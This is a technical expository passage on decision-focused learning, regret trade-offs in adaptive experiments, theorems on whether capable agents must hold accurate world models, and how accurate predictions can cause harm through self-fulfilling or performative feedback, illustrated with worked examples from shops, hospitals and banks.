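Together, the two results imply that with unlimited data, estimate-then-optimise is best if the standard deviation is exactly 10, but the ranking reverses if it is 10.001. Almost every real model is at least slightly wrong, so the theorem for correct models might seem useless.

A model with a small error can be good enough for a small dataset but too crude for a large one. With 100 days of records, estimate-then-optimise gives the shop a lower average regret if the true standard deviation is between about 9 and 11.3. The order it chooses is slightly off target, but it varies so much less that it is usually closer to the best order. With 10,000 days, the range shrinks to between about 9.9 and 10.1.

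Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general theory in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. They compared the error from the model with the error from a limited sample, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also included a method with no model, which chooses the decision that would have been cheapest on past data. In the shop, this method gives the same order quantity as decision-focused learning, because the shop has one product and one unknown parameter. The two methods differ when a single parameter affects the orders for several products. The table gives their ranking by regret.

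| Model error compared with sampling error | Estimate-then-optimise | Decision-focused learning | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

When the two errors are about equal, estimate-then-optimise varies least from sample to sample but is furthest off target on average. Using no model varies most but is closest to the target on average, and decision-focused learning is in between on both counts. Lan and colleagues simulated an ordering problem with several products, in which leftover stock cost five times as much as a shortage, and made the model wrong in two different ways. Decision-focused learning had the lowest regret in both cases when the errors were about equal. It can therefore be the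 best compromise, but two simulations of one kind of problem are too little evidence that it usually is.

The size of a model's error is not enough to predict how much harm it will do, because some errors hardly affect the decision. Lan and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a normal distribution with an unknown mean, when the true distribution is tilted slightly towards high values and is not normal. A small tilt has almost the same effect as a small shift in the mean, so maximum likelihood compensates by adjusting the mean, and the decision is nearly as good as if the model had been correct.

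In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) split regret into three parts. One does not shrink as the sample size n grows, another shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the last in proportion to 1/n. Decision-focused learning is always at least as good on the first two parts as fitting a model of the world first, which they call a "universal double benefit".

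The shop example shows why decision-focused learning does better on the 1/√n part. When the true standard deviation is 15, decision-focused learning settles at the bottom of the cost curve, where ordering one cake too many or too few makes almost no difference. Estimate-then-optimise settles on the slope, where each extra cake adds noticeably to the average cost and each cake fewer reduces it. These changes cancel out on average but make the results less predictable. However, estimate-then-optimise does better on the 1/n part if the model is right or nearly right, so it can still make very large regrets less common when the other two parts are small enough.

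### Choosing without knowing how wrong the model is

A practitioner seldom knows which row of the table applies, so it helps to compare the losses from each possible mistake. If the shop uses decision-focused learning when its model is right, the extra regret is about 0.09 a day after 100 days and 0.009 after 1,000. If it uses estimate-then-optimise when the standard deviation is really 15, it loses about 1.29 a day for as long as it keeps the model. Decision-focused learning is therefore safer with plenty of data. Estimate-then-optimise is more attractive when data is scarce and the model has good independent support, and it is usually easier to compute.

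The obvious test is to compare the two methods' costs on records that neither has used. This is worth doing, but it can be slow. When the true standard deviation is 15, the difference in cost between the two orders varies so much from day to day that the shop would need about 300 days of unused records before the average difference reached twice its standard error.

Checking the model can be much quicker. A month of records would normally be enough to show that the standard deviation is well above 10. The shop could then estimate the standard deviation as well as the mean, and estimate-then-optimise would eventually find the best order whenever demand is normally distributed. The variance of its order would be about 1.5 times what it would be if the shop knew the standard deviation, but only about two thirds of the variance under decision-focused learning. So a practitioner who finds that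 a model is wrong should consider improving it before abandoning estimate-then-optimise. Decision-focused learning is most useful for the errors that remain, especially when a better model would need more data than anyone has.

### When the goal changes

A model fitted to one decision may be a poor guide to another. Suppose a new toll raises the cost of the fixed route from 1 to 1.5. The variable route is now cheaper in all four conditions. A driver using the line 0.5 + 0.6x, which used to give the right choice every time, now wrongly takes the fixed route when x is 2 or 3 and loses an average of 0.075 per trip. A driver using the least-squares line makes this mistake only when x is 3 and loses an average of 0.025 per trip.

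The shop has the same problem if its supplier cuts the price of a cake from 5 to 1. An unsold cake now loses 1 and a missed sale loses 5, so the best order rises to 114.5. If the shop uses estimate-then-optimise with the true mean of 100, it orders 109.7 and its regret is still 1.29 a day. With the false mean of 95.2, it would order only 104.8 and its regret would be 5.6 a day, because the error in the mean now adds to the error in the standard deviation instead of cancelling it.

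Liu's tutorial describes a property of the decision loss that increases this risk. If costs are linear, multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number changes neither the decisions nor the loss. A model that forecasts costs of 10 and 12 for two routes that really cost 1 and 1.2 gets a perfect score, but its forecasts would badly mislead a driver who had to compare either route with a train ticket or budget for travel.

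The shop can avoid most of the loss by refitting the model with the new prices, if it has kept its records and notices that the old model no longer suits its goal. Decision-focused learning can also keep its advantage when circumstances change. When Lee and colleagues changed which decisions were allowed, their method still did better than its rivals. But that is different from changing what each outcome is worth, as the supplier did. The case for fitting the world first is therefore strongest when many people will use the same forecast or when prices and priorities change often.

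### Choosing what to learn about

The same choice arises before fitting, when deciding which data to collect. Someone who wants to forecast the variable route's cost accurately should observe it in all four conditions, but someone who only wants to choose the cheaper route will learn most from conditions where the two costs are close. In Liu's version of the example, observations far from the point where the best route changes improve the forecast but hardly affect the decision. Collecting data only near that point saves effort, but leaves the driver poorly informed if a toll moves it.

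In medicine, collecting data can also harm people. Suppose that one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 40%, but nobody knows this yet. A traditional trial gives each treatment to half the patients. An adaptive experiment uses the results so far to decide which treatment the next patient gets. If its algorithm is designed to minimise regret, it will soon give almost everyone the treatment that seems better. More patients recover during the experiment than in a traditional trial, but the researchers learn little about the other treatment.

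The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients. Regret here is the total number of cures lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment. For simplicity, the calculation treats the number of patients who get each treatment as fixed in advance.

| Patients given the worse treatment | Expected cures lost | Standard error of the estimated effect | Chance that the worse treatment looks better |
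|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.031 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 100 | 20 | 0.052 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.111 | 3.5% |

The true treatment effect is 0.20. If only 20 patients get the worse treatment, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.42, so the researchers can't rule out that the treatments are equally good.

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, proved that no clever design can avoid this trade-off. Let ν stand for a possible pair of treatments, e for the average size of the error in the estimated effect after n patients, and R for the total regret. For two treatments whose effects differ by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, the bound is

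max over ν of [e(n) × √R(n)] ≥ a positive constant.

This limit holds for every rule for assigning patients and every method of estimating the effect, and its constant does not depend on n. At the limit, halving the error quadruples the regret.

The proof, in the online appendix to Simchi-Levi and Wang's article, compares two situations that differ only in how well the worse treatment works. Only patients who get the worse treatment provide information about which situation is the real one, and each of them adds to the regret. If the regret is small, few patients have had the worse treatment, so no statistical method can reliably distinguish the two situations, and the estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) found the same relationship for an observer who tries to work out how good two options are by watching which one an algorithm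 chooses. The lower limit on the observer's error is again inversely proportional to the square root of the algorithm's regret.

Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed an algorithm that reaches their limit, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. It tries both treatments until one is clearly worse, then still gives the worse one to patient number t with probability proportional to 1/t^α. The researchers choose α between 0 and 1. At 0, a constant share of patients still gets the worse treatment, so the estimate improves quickly and the regret grows in proportion to n. At 1, both the regret and the information about the effect grow very slowly.

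In 1,000 simulated experiments with two treatments whose results never overlapped, the algorithm's estimate of the effect was on average within 1% of the truth, even when α was 1. But individual estimates varied more as α increased, and a traditional randomised trial gave the most precise ones. A hospital that can run the experiment only once may therefore get an estimate further from the truth than the average suggests.

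### When adaptive sampling is worth its cost

The trade-off is much milder if the researchers only need to know which treatment is better. In the table, giving the worse treatment to 100 patients instead of 500 produces 80 more cures and still leaves almost no chance of choosing wrongly. Going down to 20 patients adds another 16 cures but raises that chance to 3.5%. If doctors then gave the apparent winner to 100,000 people, that 3.5% chance would mean an expected loss of about 700 cures. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, calling the trade-off between an experiment's regret and its length "somewhat benign". A researcher can come close to the lowest possible regret without making the experiment much longer than necessary.

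Simchi-Levi and Wang's bound concerns the size of the effect, so this does not contradict it. The size matters if the better treatment is more expensive or has worse side effects. Suppose a health service would pay for the better treatment only if it cured at least 10 percentage points more patients. The true difference is 20 points, so the service should pay. With 500 patients on the worse treatment, the estimate would fall below 10 points in fewer than one in a thousand trials. With 100 patients it would do so in 2.6% of trials, and with 20 in about 18%. An experiment large enough to choose between the treatments may therefore be too small to show whether the better one is worth its price.

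Better measurement can ease the trade-off between regret and error. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies experiments in which each person gets a combination of components, such as reminders, advice and payments. The experimenter may see only the overall result or may also see a separate result for each component. Seeing the separate results can improve the trade-off considerably, and the paper's methods gain mainly through more accurate estimates. Because each person then provides information about several components at once, the experimenter can learn more without giving more people a combination that seems worse.

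## Whether good results require an accurate picture of the world

A hospital that relies on an adaptive experiment can treat its patients well while knowing little about the worse treatment. If a system could get good results with so little knowledge in every decision it faced, those results would be no evidence that it had an accurate picture of the world. If it could not, builders who aimed only at good results would end up with an accurate system as well.

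### Acting as if one held probabilities

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, seems to support convergence. One decision rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. Wald proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every undominated rule minimises average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 25 lamps to decide whether to sell a batch, and each wrong decision has a loss of 1. The best rule depends on how probable the manufacturer thought it was, before testing, that the batch was bad. If that probability was between 0.21 and 0.41, the best rule is to sell when at most two lamps are defective. The limit falls to one defective lamp if the probability was between 0.41 and 0.65, and to none if it was between 0.65 and 0.83. Tossing a coin is never best, because it is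 wrong half the time whether the batch is good or bad, while the rule that allows one defective lamp is wrong just over a quarter of the time in either case.

A manufacturer who follows an undominated rule therefore acts as if they held a probability, but that probability can be badly wrong. If only 5% of batches are bad, a rule that allows no defective lamps loses an average of 0.61 per batch, while selling every batch untested loses 0.05. The strict rule is still undominated, because any rule that does better with good batches does worse with bad ones.

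The manufacturer does not have to believe in the probability and may have copied the cutoff from a manual. An observer who does not know the losses cannot tell which probabilities would justify the rule. For example, if selling a bad batch loses 5, allowing one defective lamp is best for probabilities from 0.12 to 0.27.

Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from consistent preferences, but his theorem does not show that the probabilities match the world. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its world model is an internal representation from which one can read what it expects to follow each action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to fit a world model and a set of goals even to an agent that acts at random. To show that acting well requires an accurate picture of the world, a theorem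 has to compare the agent's choices with how the environment really works.

### Low regret when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies what would happen if somebody intervened to change part of the environment, as well as which things usually happen together.

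The theorem covers single decisions that do not alter the environment. The clinic's decision qualifies because treating a patient does not change whether that patient would have come to harm without treatment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The interventions include fixing any variable at a chosen value, shifting it, and mixing such changes in any proportions. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which some variable never affects the average payoff.

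The proof uses the agent's decisions to measure the environment. Suppose an infection harms an unknown fraction q of untreated patients. The agent faces a series of populations in which the share m of patients with the infection varies, and something protects everyone else from harm. Leaving patients untreated has an expected loss of 20mq and treating them has a loss of 1, so the best decision changes when m = 1/(20q). If the agent starts treating when m reaches 0.25, then q must be 1/(20 × 0.25) = 0.20. Repeating this with populations in which nobody has the infection shows whether the infection causes the harm or only accompanies it.

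An agent with some regret gives a less exact estimate of q. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may start treating when the expected loss without treatment is anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the estimate will then fall between about 0.18 and 0.22. Richens and Everitt proved that when regret is small, the model's error generally grows in proportion to it, although the recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that a slightly inaccurate causal model is enough to find decisions with slight regret. They then recovered causal models from the decisions of imperfect agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the errors varied with regret.

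A system that has to handle only a few changes can do so with a much less complete model of the world than one that has to handle a wide range of interventions. A hospital's sepsis warning, for example, may have to handle a new laboratory test or an older population, but nobody expects it to work in every population an experimenter could invent.

### Low regret for many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, these probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the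 best possible agent.

The proof relies on giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observing which it attempts. Suppose each press of a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p, and a robot has to press it ten times. The robot must first press either a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or a blue button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When p is 0.3, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the best choice is blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. An observer who sees the robot make these choices can infer that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses instead of ten, a perfect robot's choices would narrow the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

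For imperfect agents, the theorem limits the error in each recovered probability p̂ to

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an outcome has a probability of 0.3 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.09 for goals with 101 steps and 0.009 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible must have a good model if it keeps up that rate on long enough goals. But the formula allows large relative errors for rare events. If the probability is 0.001, a perfect agent with 101-step goals could have an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A very capable agent can therefore still know little about rare harms.

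The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even when an agent chooses optimally for one-step goals, its choices do not narrow down the probability of any transition. A robot whose goal is to open a door at the next step only needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It will make the same choice whether the levers work 90% and 20% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time.

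In an experiment, researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agent could handle with little regret. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold under weaker assumptions, though one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

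This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, as even a thermostat stuck on "off" does. This is weaker than the theorem's slogan, which is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

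The newer theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also requires the agent to know less than the theorem about changing environments does. An agent that knows what follows each action can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause once somebody starts intervening on one of them.

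### Agents that have to remember

In both theorems, the agent knows what goal it has or what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. Suppose two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there. An agent whose memory is the same in both will act the same way in both, so it must often be wrong in at least one. If it is right at least 90% of the time in each, the distributions of its memory contents in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

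One experiment used a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, but in half the trials the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and it can find this out only by trying one. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 75% to 88% for agents with memory. This gap overstates the value of memory, because the agents without it could have succeeded half the time by always committing to one arm, but their training did not find that policy. The contents of the agents' memory are better evidence. When agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not tell from their memory whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

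Yamin and colleagues also proved that an observer can decode the probabilities of what each action leads to from an agent's memory, if the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent would do at a varied set of test goals. The result follows largely from this assumption, since anyone who can predict the results of enough different goals already has most of the information in those probabilities. In the corridor, a decoder that used the memory of one type of agent mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored memory.

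### Models that keep only what affects the reward

An agent's memory does not have to distinguish environments that call for the same actions. Builders of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, have deliberately used this freedom. A value-equivalent model gives the same expected rewards as the real environment for the policies and goals under consideration, but can be wrong about everything else. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, promising moves and the eventual value of a position. Its training does not require the model to reproduce the next position on the board.

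Suppose an action leads to one of three states, worth 10, 4 and 0, with true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its expected value is 3.2. A model with probabilities of 0.32, 0 and 0.68 gives the same expected value, so it is just as useful for deciding whether to take the action, even though it treats the second state as impossible when its true probability is 0.3.

Suppose a second goal values only the middle state, at 10. The true expected value is then 3, but the false model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right expected value for both goals, because the two expected values and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determine all three probabilities. An action with more possible results would need more goals. Value equivalence is therefore an argument against convergence when there are few goals, but it becomes an argument for convergence as more are added.

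### Fitness beats truth

The best-known argument that acting well does not require an accurate picture of the world comes from the study of perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works. Mark (2010) argued that such an interface also saves an animal time and energy because it requires less information. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, tried to prove that natural selection favours such an interface even when accurate perception takes no extra time or energy.

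"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" compares two strategies for an animal choosing between signals. "Truth" works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state is worth most. "Fitness-only" chooses the signal with the highest average payoff. The paper's example has three foods, each of which can give off either of two smells.

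| Food | Value | Probability given the first smell | Probability given the second smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

An agent using the Truth strategy takes the first smell to mean B and the second to mean C, so it chooses the first and averages 5. An agent using the Fitness-only strategy chooses the second and averages 6.6, because the second smell comes from the excellent food A more often than the first does.

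Under the theorem, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of signals. With ten signals, this minimum is 78%. Prakash and colleagues conclude that trying to estimate the true state of the world brings no evolutionary benefit.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Fitness-only depends on accurate probabilities. Both strategies start from the probabilities in the table, but Truth then discards all but the most probable food. If Fitness-only wrongly left out A, its expected values would be 3.75 for the first smell and 3.25 for the second, so it would choose the first and do no better than Truth. The winning strategy is Lindley's, which starts from probabilities and then brings in utilities. The example shows only that a single best guess is a poor basis for a decision.

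The 78% figure is also doubtful. The proof derives it by counting the ways the two strategies' top-ranked signals could be paired, as if all pairings were equally likely. But both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, so they will often rank the same signal highest. If every signal identified one food almost with certainty, they would nearly always make the same choice.

### Perception that serves many tasks

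Hoffman's idea does not depend entirely on this theorem. If an animal can perceive only a few categories, it may do best with categories that track usefulness. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. When choosing where to lay eggs, the frog can safely perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if the best food lives in fresh water, a frog that cannot tell those pools apart will go hungry.

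Berke and colleagues simulated evolution to test the effect of adding tasks. Their agents perceived 11 different amounts of a resource only as red or green, and inherited the scheme that assigned a colour to each amount. On each round, an agent knew how much every amount was worth for the current task and chose the colour with the higher average payoff. The researchers counted a scheme as truthful if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. A truthful scheme came to dominate in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

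This is a low standard of truth, since an agent with a truthful scheme still perceives only "more" or "less". The payoffs also changed smoothly with the amount, so neighbouring amounts usually deserved the same treatment. If the payoffs had varied at random, grouping neighbouring amounts would have had no advantage. The result also requires perception to stay the same when the task changes. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception does, because visual illusions persist even after we learn that they are illusions, but they acknowledge that psychologists dispute this.

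Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, similarly replies that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. A bee landing on an uneven surface has to choose among a vast number of possible movements, and a mistake about where things are could spoil almost any of them.

False beliefs can still lead to good results when they change how others fare. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated 500 agents that decided whether to cooperate with their neighbours, which reduced their own payoffs. Each agent acted on inherited beliefs about the payoffs, while the real payoffs determined which agents reproduced. When cooperating gave the neighbour a little over four times what the agent gave up, most agents evolved false beliefs that made cooperation look like the only sensible choice, and the group prospered. When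 it gave the neighbour only about twice as much, most evolved roughly correct beliefs. The simulation involved just one game, so it does not show that such delusions would survive a variety of tasks.

### Which distinctions matter

How well a system serves a narrow goal depends on which information it keeps, as well as how much. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) tests exhaustively whether such a system does better with less information, using a world with four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the first digit, a representation that only separates the states beginning with 0 from those beginning with 1 retains one bit of information and is always right. Another representation, which confuses 00 with 10 but identifies the other two states exactly, retains 1.5 bits on average but can be right at most 75% of the time.

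The first representation does better because it keeps the relevant distinction, not because it keeps less. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every representation with every more detailed version of itself on three tasks: naming the first digit, naming the second, and saying whether the two differ. The more detailed version could do better in 90 of the 135 comparisons and equally well in the other 45. Unless detail itself has a drawback, the more detailed version can never do worse, because an agent can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need.

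Their results also show that adding a second goal can require a system to distinguish more states. Two categories are enough to perform any one of the three tasks perfectly, but performing any two perfectly requires distinguishing all four states, because the correct answers to both tasks together identify the state.

The two sides of the debate therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. A system with one goal can succeed with a false or very incomplete picture of the world. Each additional goal it achieves rules out some false pictures, provided the goals are different enough to depend on different facts. Training on many goals is not evidence of an accurate picture if the system fails at most of them.

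Most deployed decision systems, such as pretrial risk scores and models that select patients by predicted cost, perform narrow tasks. None of the theorems implies that a system with a good record at such a task has an accurate picture of defendants or patients, so anyone who needs that accuracy would need to test for it separately. The argument that good results require an accurate picture of the world is much stronger for general-purpose agents that carry out long and varied tasks, although even for them it is weak for rare events.

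### Correct readings followed by wrong actions

An accurate picture does not guarantee good actions either. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and 17 fast AI systems that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In each of 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the situations where they chose a wrong action.

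That range makes accuracy look less useful than it was. These systems read most situations correctly, so most of their errors would have followed a correct reading even if accuracy had no effect on the error rate. The table gives figures for three of the six systems. JEV is a commercial model built for fast choices, and Gemma-4-31B is an open-weight language model.

| System | Situations read correctly | Wrong actions after a correct reading | Wrong actions after a misreading | Share of errors that followed a correct reading |
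|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 83% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 10% | 30% | 85% |

All three systems chose wrongly much more often after misreading a situation. Part of the difference may arise because some situations are harder both to read and to act on. More importantly, even when the systems got every measured fact right, they chose the wrong action in 10% to 21% of situations (third column).

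Some of those actions may have depended on facts that nobody asked about. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules completely determined the right action. JEV answered questions about these facts almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when it saw only a list of the facts. From the full history of events, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%. JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. Gemma had almost no difficulty doing both, and most of GPT-6.1's errors in this test came from misreading a fact.

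In the original situations, supplying the correct facts helped much less, usually by three to seven percentage points for the fast systems. In the simulated household, listing the facts a planner would need raised JEV's accuracy by 5 points, whereas naming the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it, raised it by 16. The scoring was also too strict for the strongest model. Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of the actions that were marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly. They found that the action was as good as any other in 34% of these cases in the household simulator and 96% in one of the text games.

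## How an accurate prediction can cause harm

When a hospital acts on a correct forecast, the resulting harm can make the forecast seem even more accurate. This can make the mistake harder to notice than when a system assesses a situation correctly but then chooses the wrong action.

In an invented case, a hospital gives the same burdensome treatment to everyone with a certain disease. In one group of patients 80% survive. In another 60% survive, but only 30% would without the treatment. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly forecasts survival of 80% and 60%. The doctors want to spare patients a treatment that seems unlikely to save them, so they withhold it from the group with the worse forecast. Survival in that group falls to 30%.

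For every hundred patients in that group, 30 more now die. Because the doctors have made this group's outcomes worse, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.62 to 0.75. When a model gives only two different forecasts, AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of those who died who had the lower one. If the groups are the same size, these shares were 80/140 (57%) and 40/60 (67%) before the change, and are 80/110 (73%) and 70/90 (78%) after it.

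### When harm looks like success

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about what it predicts, through the decisions based on it. In the paper's example, also hypothetical, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it keeps the treatment for those with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients. Doctors reason similarly when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

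The formal result concerns one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and two groups of patients. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everybody or nobody. Now they treat only patients whose forecast is above a cutoff, which means they treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC is at least as high under the new policy as under the old one, and harmful if either group's outcomes get worse.

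A model that forecasts survival is harmful exactly when it leads doctors to stop treating a group that the treatment helped or start treating a group that the treatment hurts. If the treatment never lowers either group's chance of survival, and neither survival nor death is certain in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. Under these conditions, the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling if doctors used to treat everyone and now withhold a helpful treatment from the group with the worse forecast.

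Only one group's treatment changes, so AUROC can rise either because the group with the better outlook has improved or because the group with the worse outlook has deteriorated. The table shows how to tell which happened. It omits cases where nothing changed.

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
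| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on the old records, so a highly accurate model can still cause harm. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations make such harm plausible in ordinary medicine, but they do not show how many hospitals have been affected.

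### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have given the hospital a better warning than AUROC, because the model predicted 60% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. But a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment may still have achieved nothing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) prove this in an earlier version of the paper.

The two groups have different forecasts, so a model that is calibrated on the old records must forecast each group's survival rate under the old policy. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the same forecasts must also equal the survival rates under the new policy. Neither group's survival has therefore changed. Let T be 1 if doctors treat a group and 0 if they do not, and let s₁ and s₀ be the group's survival rates with and without treatment. Then

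change in survival = (T_new − T_old) × (s₁ − s₀).

In the invented case, this is (0 − 1) × (0.60 − 0.30) = −0.30. The product is zero only if the doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment has no effect on the group.

The argument assumes that the mix of patients has not changed, that nothing else has affected their survival, and that the model gives the groups different forecasts. If two kinds of patient share a forecast, withdrawing a treatment that helped one kind and hurt the other could change who lives but leave the model calibrated. Even then, overall survival cannot have changed, because a calibrated model's average forecast equals the overall survival rate, and the same mix of patients gets the same average forecast.

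Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because survival is not the only outcome that matters. If the cancer centre's model had identified patients whose survival radiotherapy did not improve, withholding it would have spared them the side effects and left the model calibrated for survival.

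### Accurate on the data it creates

A hospital that notices the gap between 60% and 30% might restore the treatment, or it might decide that the model is out of date and retrain it on the latest records. The new model will forecast 30% for the second group, the doctors will go on withholding treatment, and 30% will survive. Its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, and further retraining will change nothing.

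Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such feedback. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They instead write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is stable if

θ* minimises the average loss of θ on data from D(θ*),

and optimal if

θ* minimises the average loss of θ on data from D(θ).

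A stable model is the best one for the data it helped to create. Finding an optimal model requires evaluating each candidate on the data it would create, most of which nobody has seen.

The two can differ. Suppose the doctors treat only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 70%. The table shows the results of different forecasts for the second group.

| Forecast | Doctors' decision | Actual survival |
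|---|---|---|
| 30% | Withhold | 30% |
| 60% | Withhold | 30% |
| 75% | Treat | 60% |

The only accurate forecast is 30%, but it leads to 30 survivors per hundred patients, whereas the inaccurate forecast of 75% leads to 60. The 30% forecast is stable, and it is also optimal if the loss is squared error, but not if the loss is the number of deaths. A proof that a model is optimal is therefore reassuring only if the loss measures what matters to the people affected.

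Stable and optimal models can differ on squared error too. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant's probability of default is 0.05 plus half the bank's forecast. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0.30, 20% of these applicants will default. If it keeps retraining, its forecasts will go from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.125 and settle at 0.10, where the forecast matches the default rate. If the bank forecast zero instead, only 5% would default. The average squared error would also be lower, 0.05 instead of 0.09, because the outcomes would be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning from steering, and here the bank would reduce its error entirely by steering.

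Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, and that stable and optimal models are close together, if the loss is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Without such conditions, neither result is guaranteed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the largest average loss.

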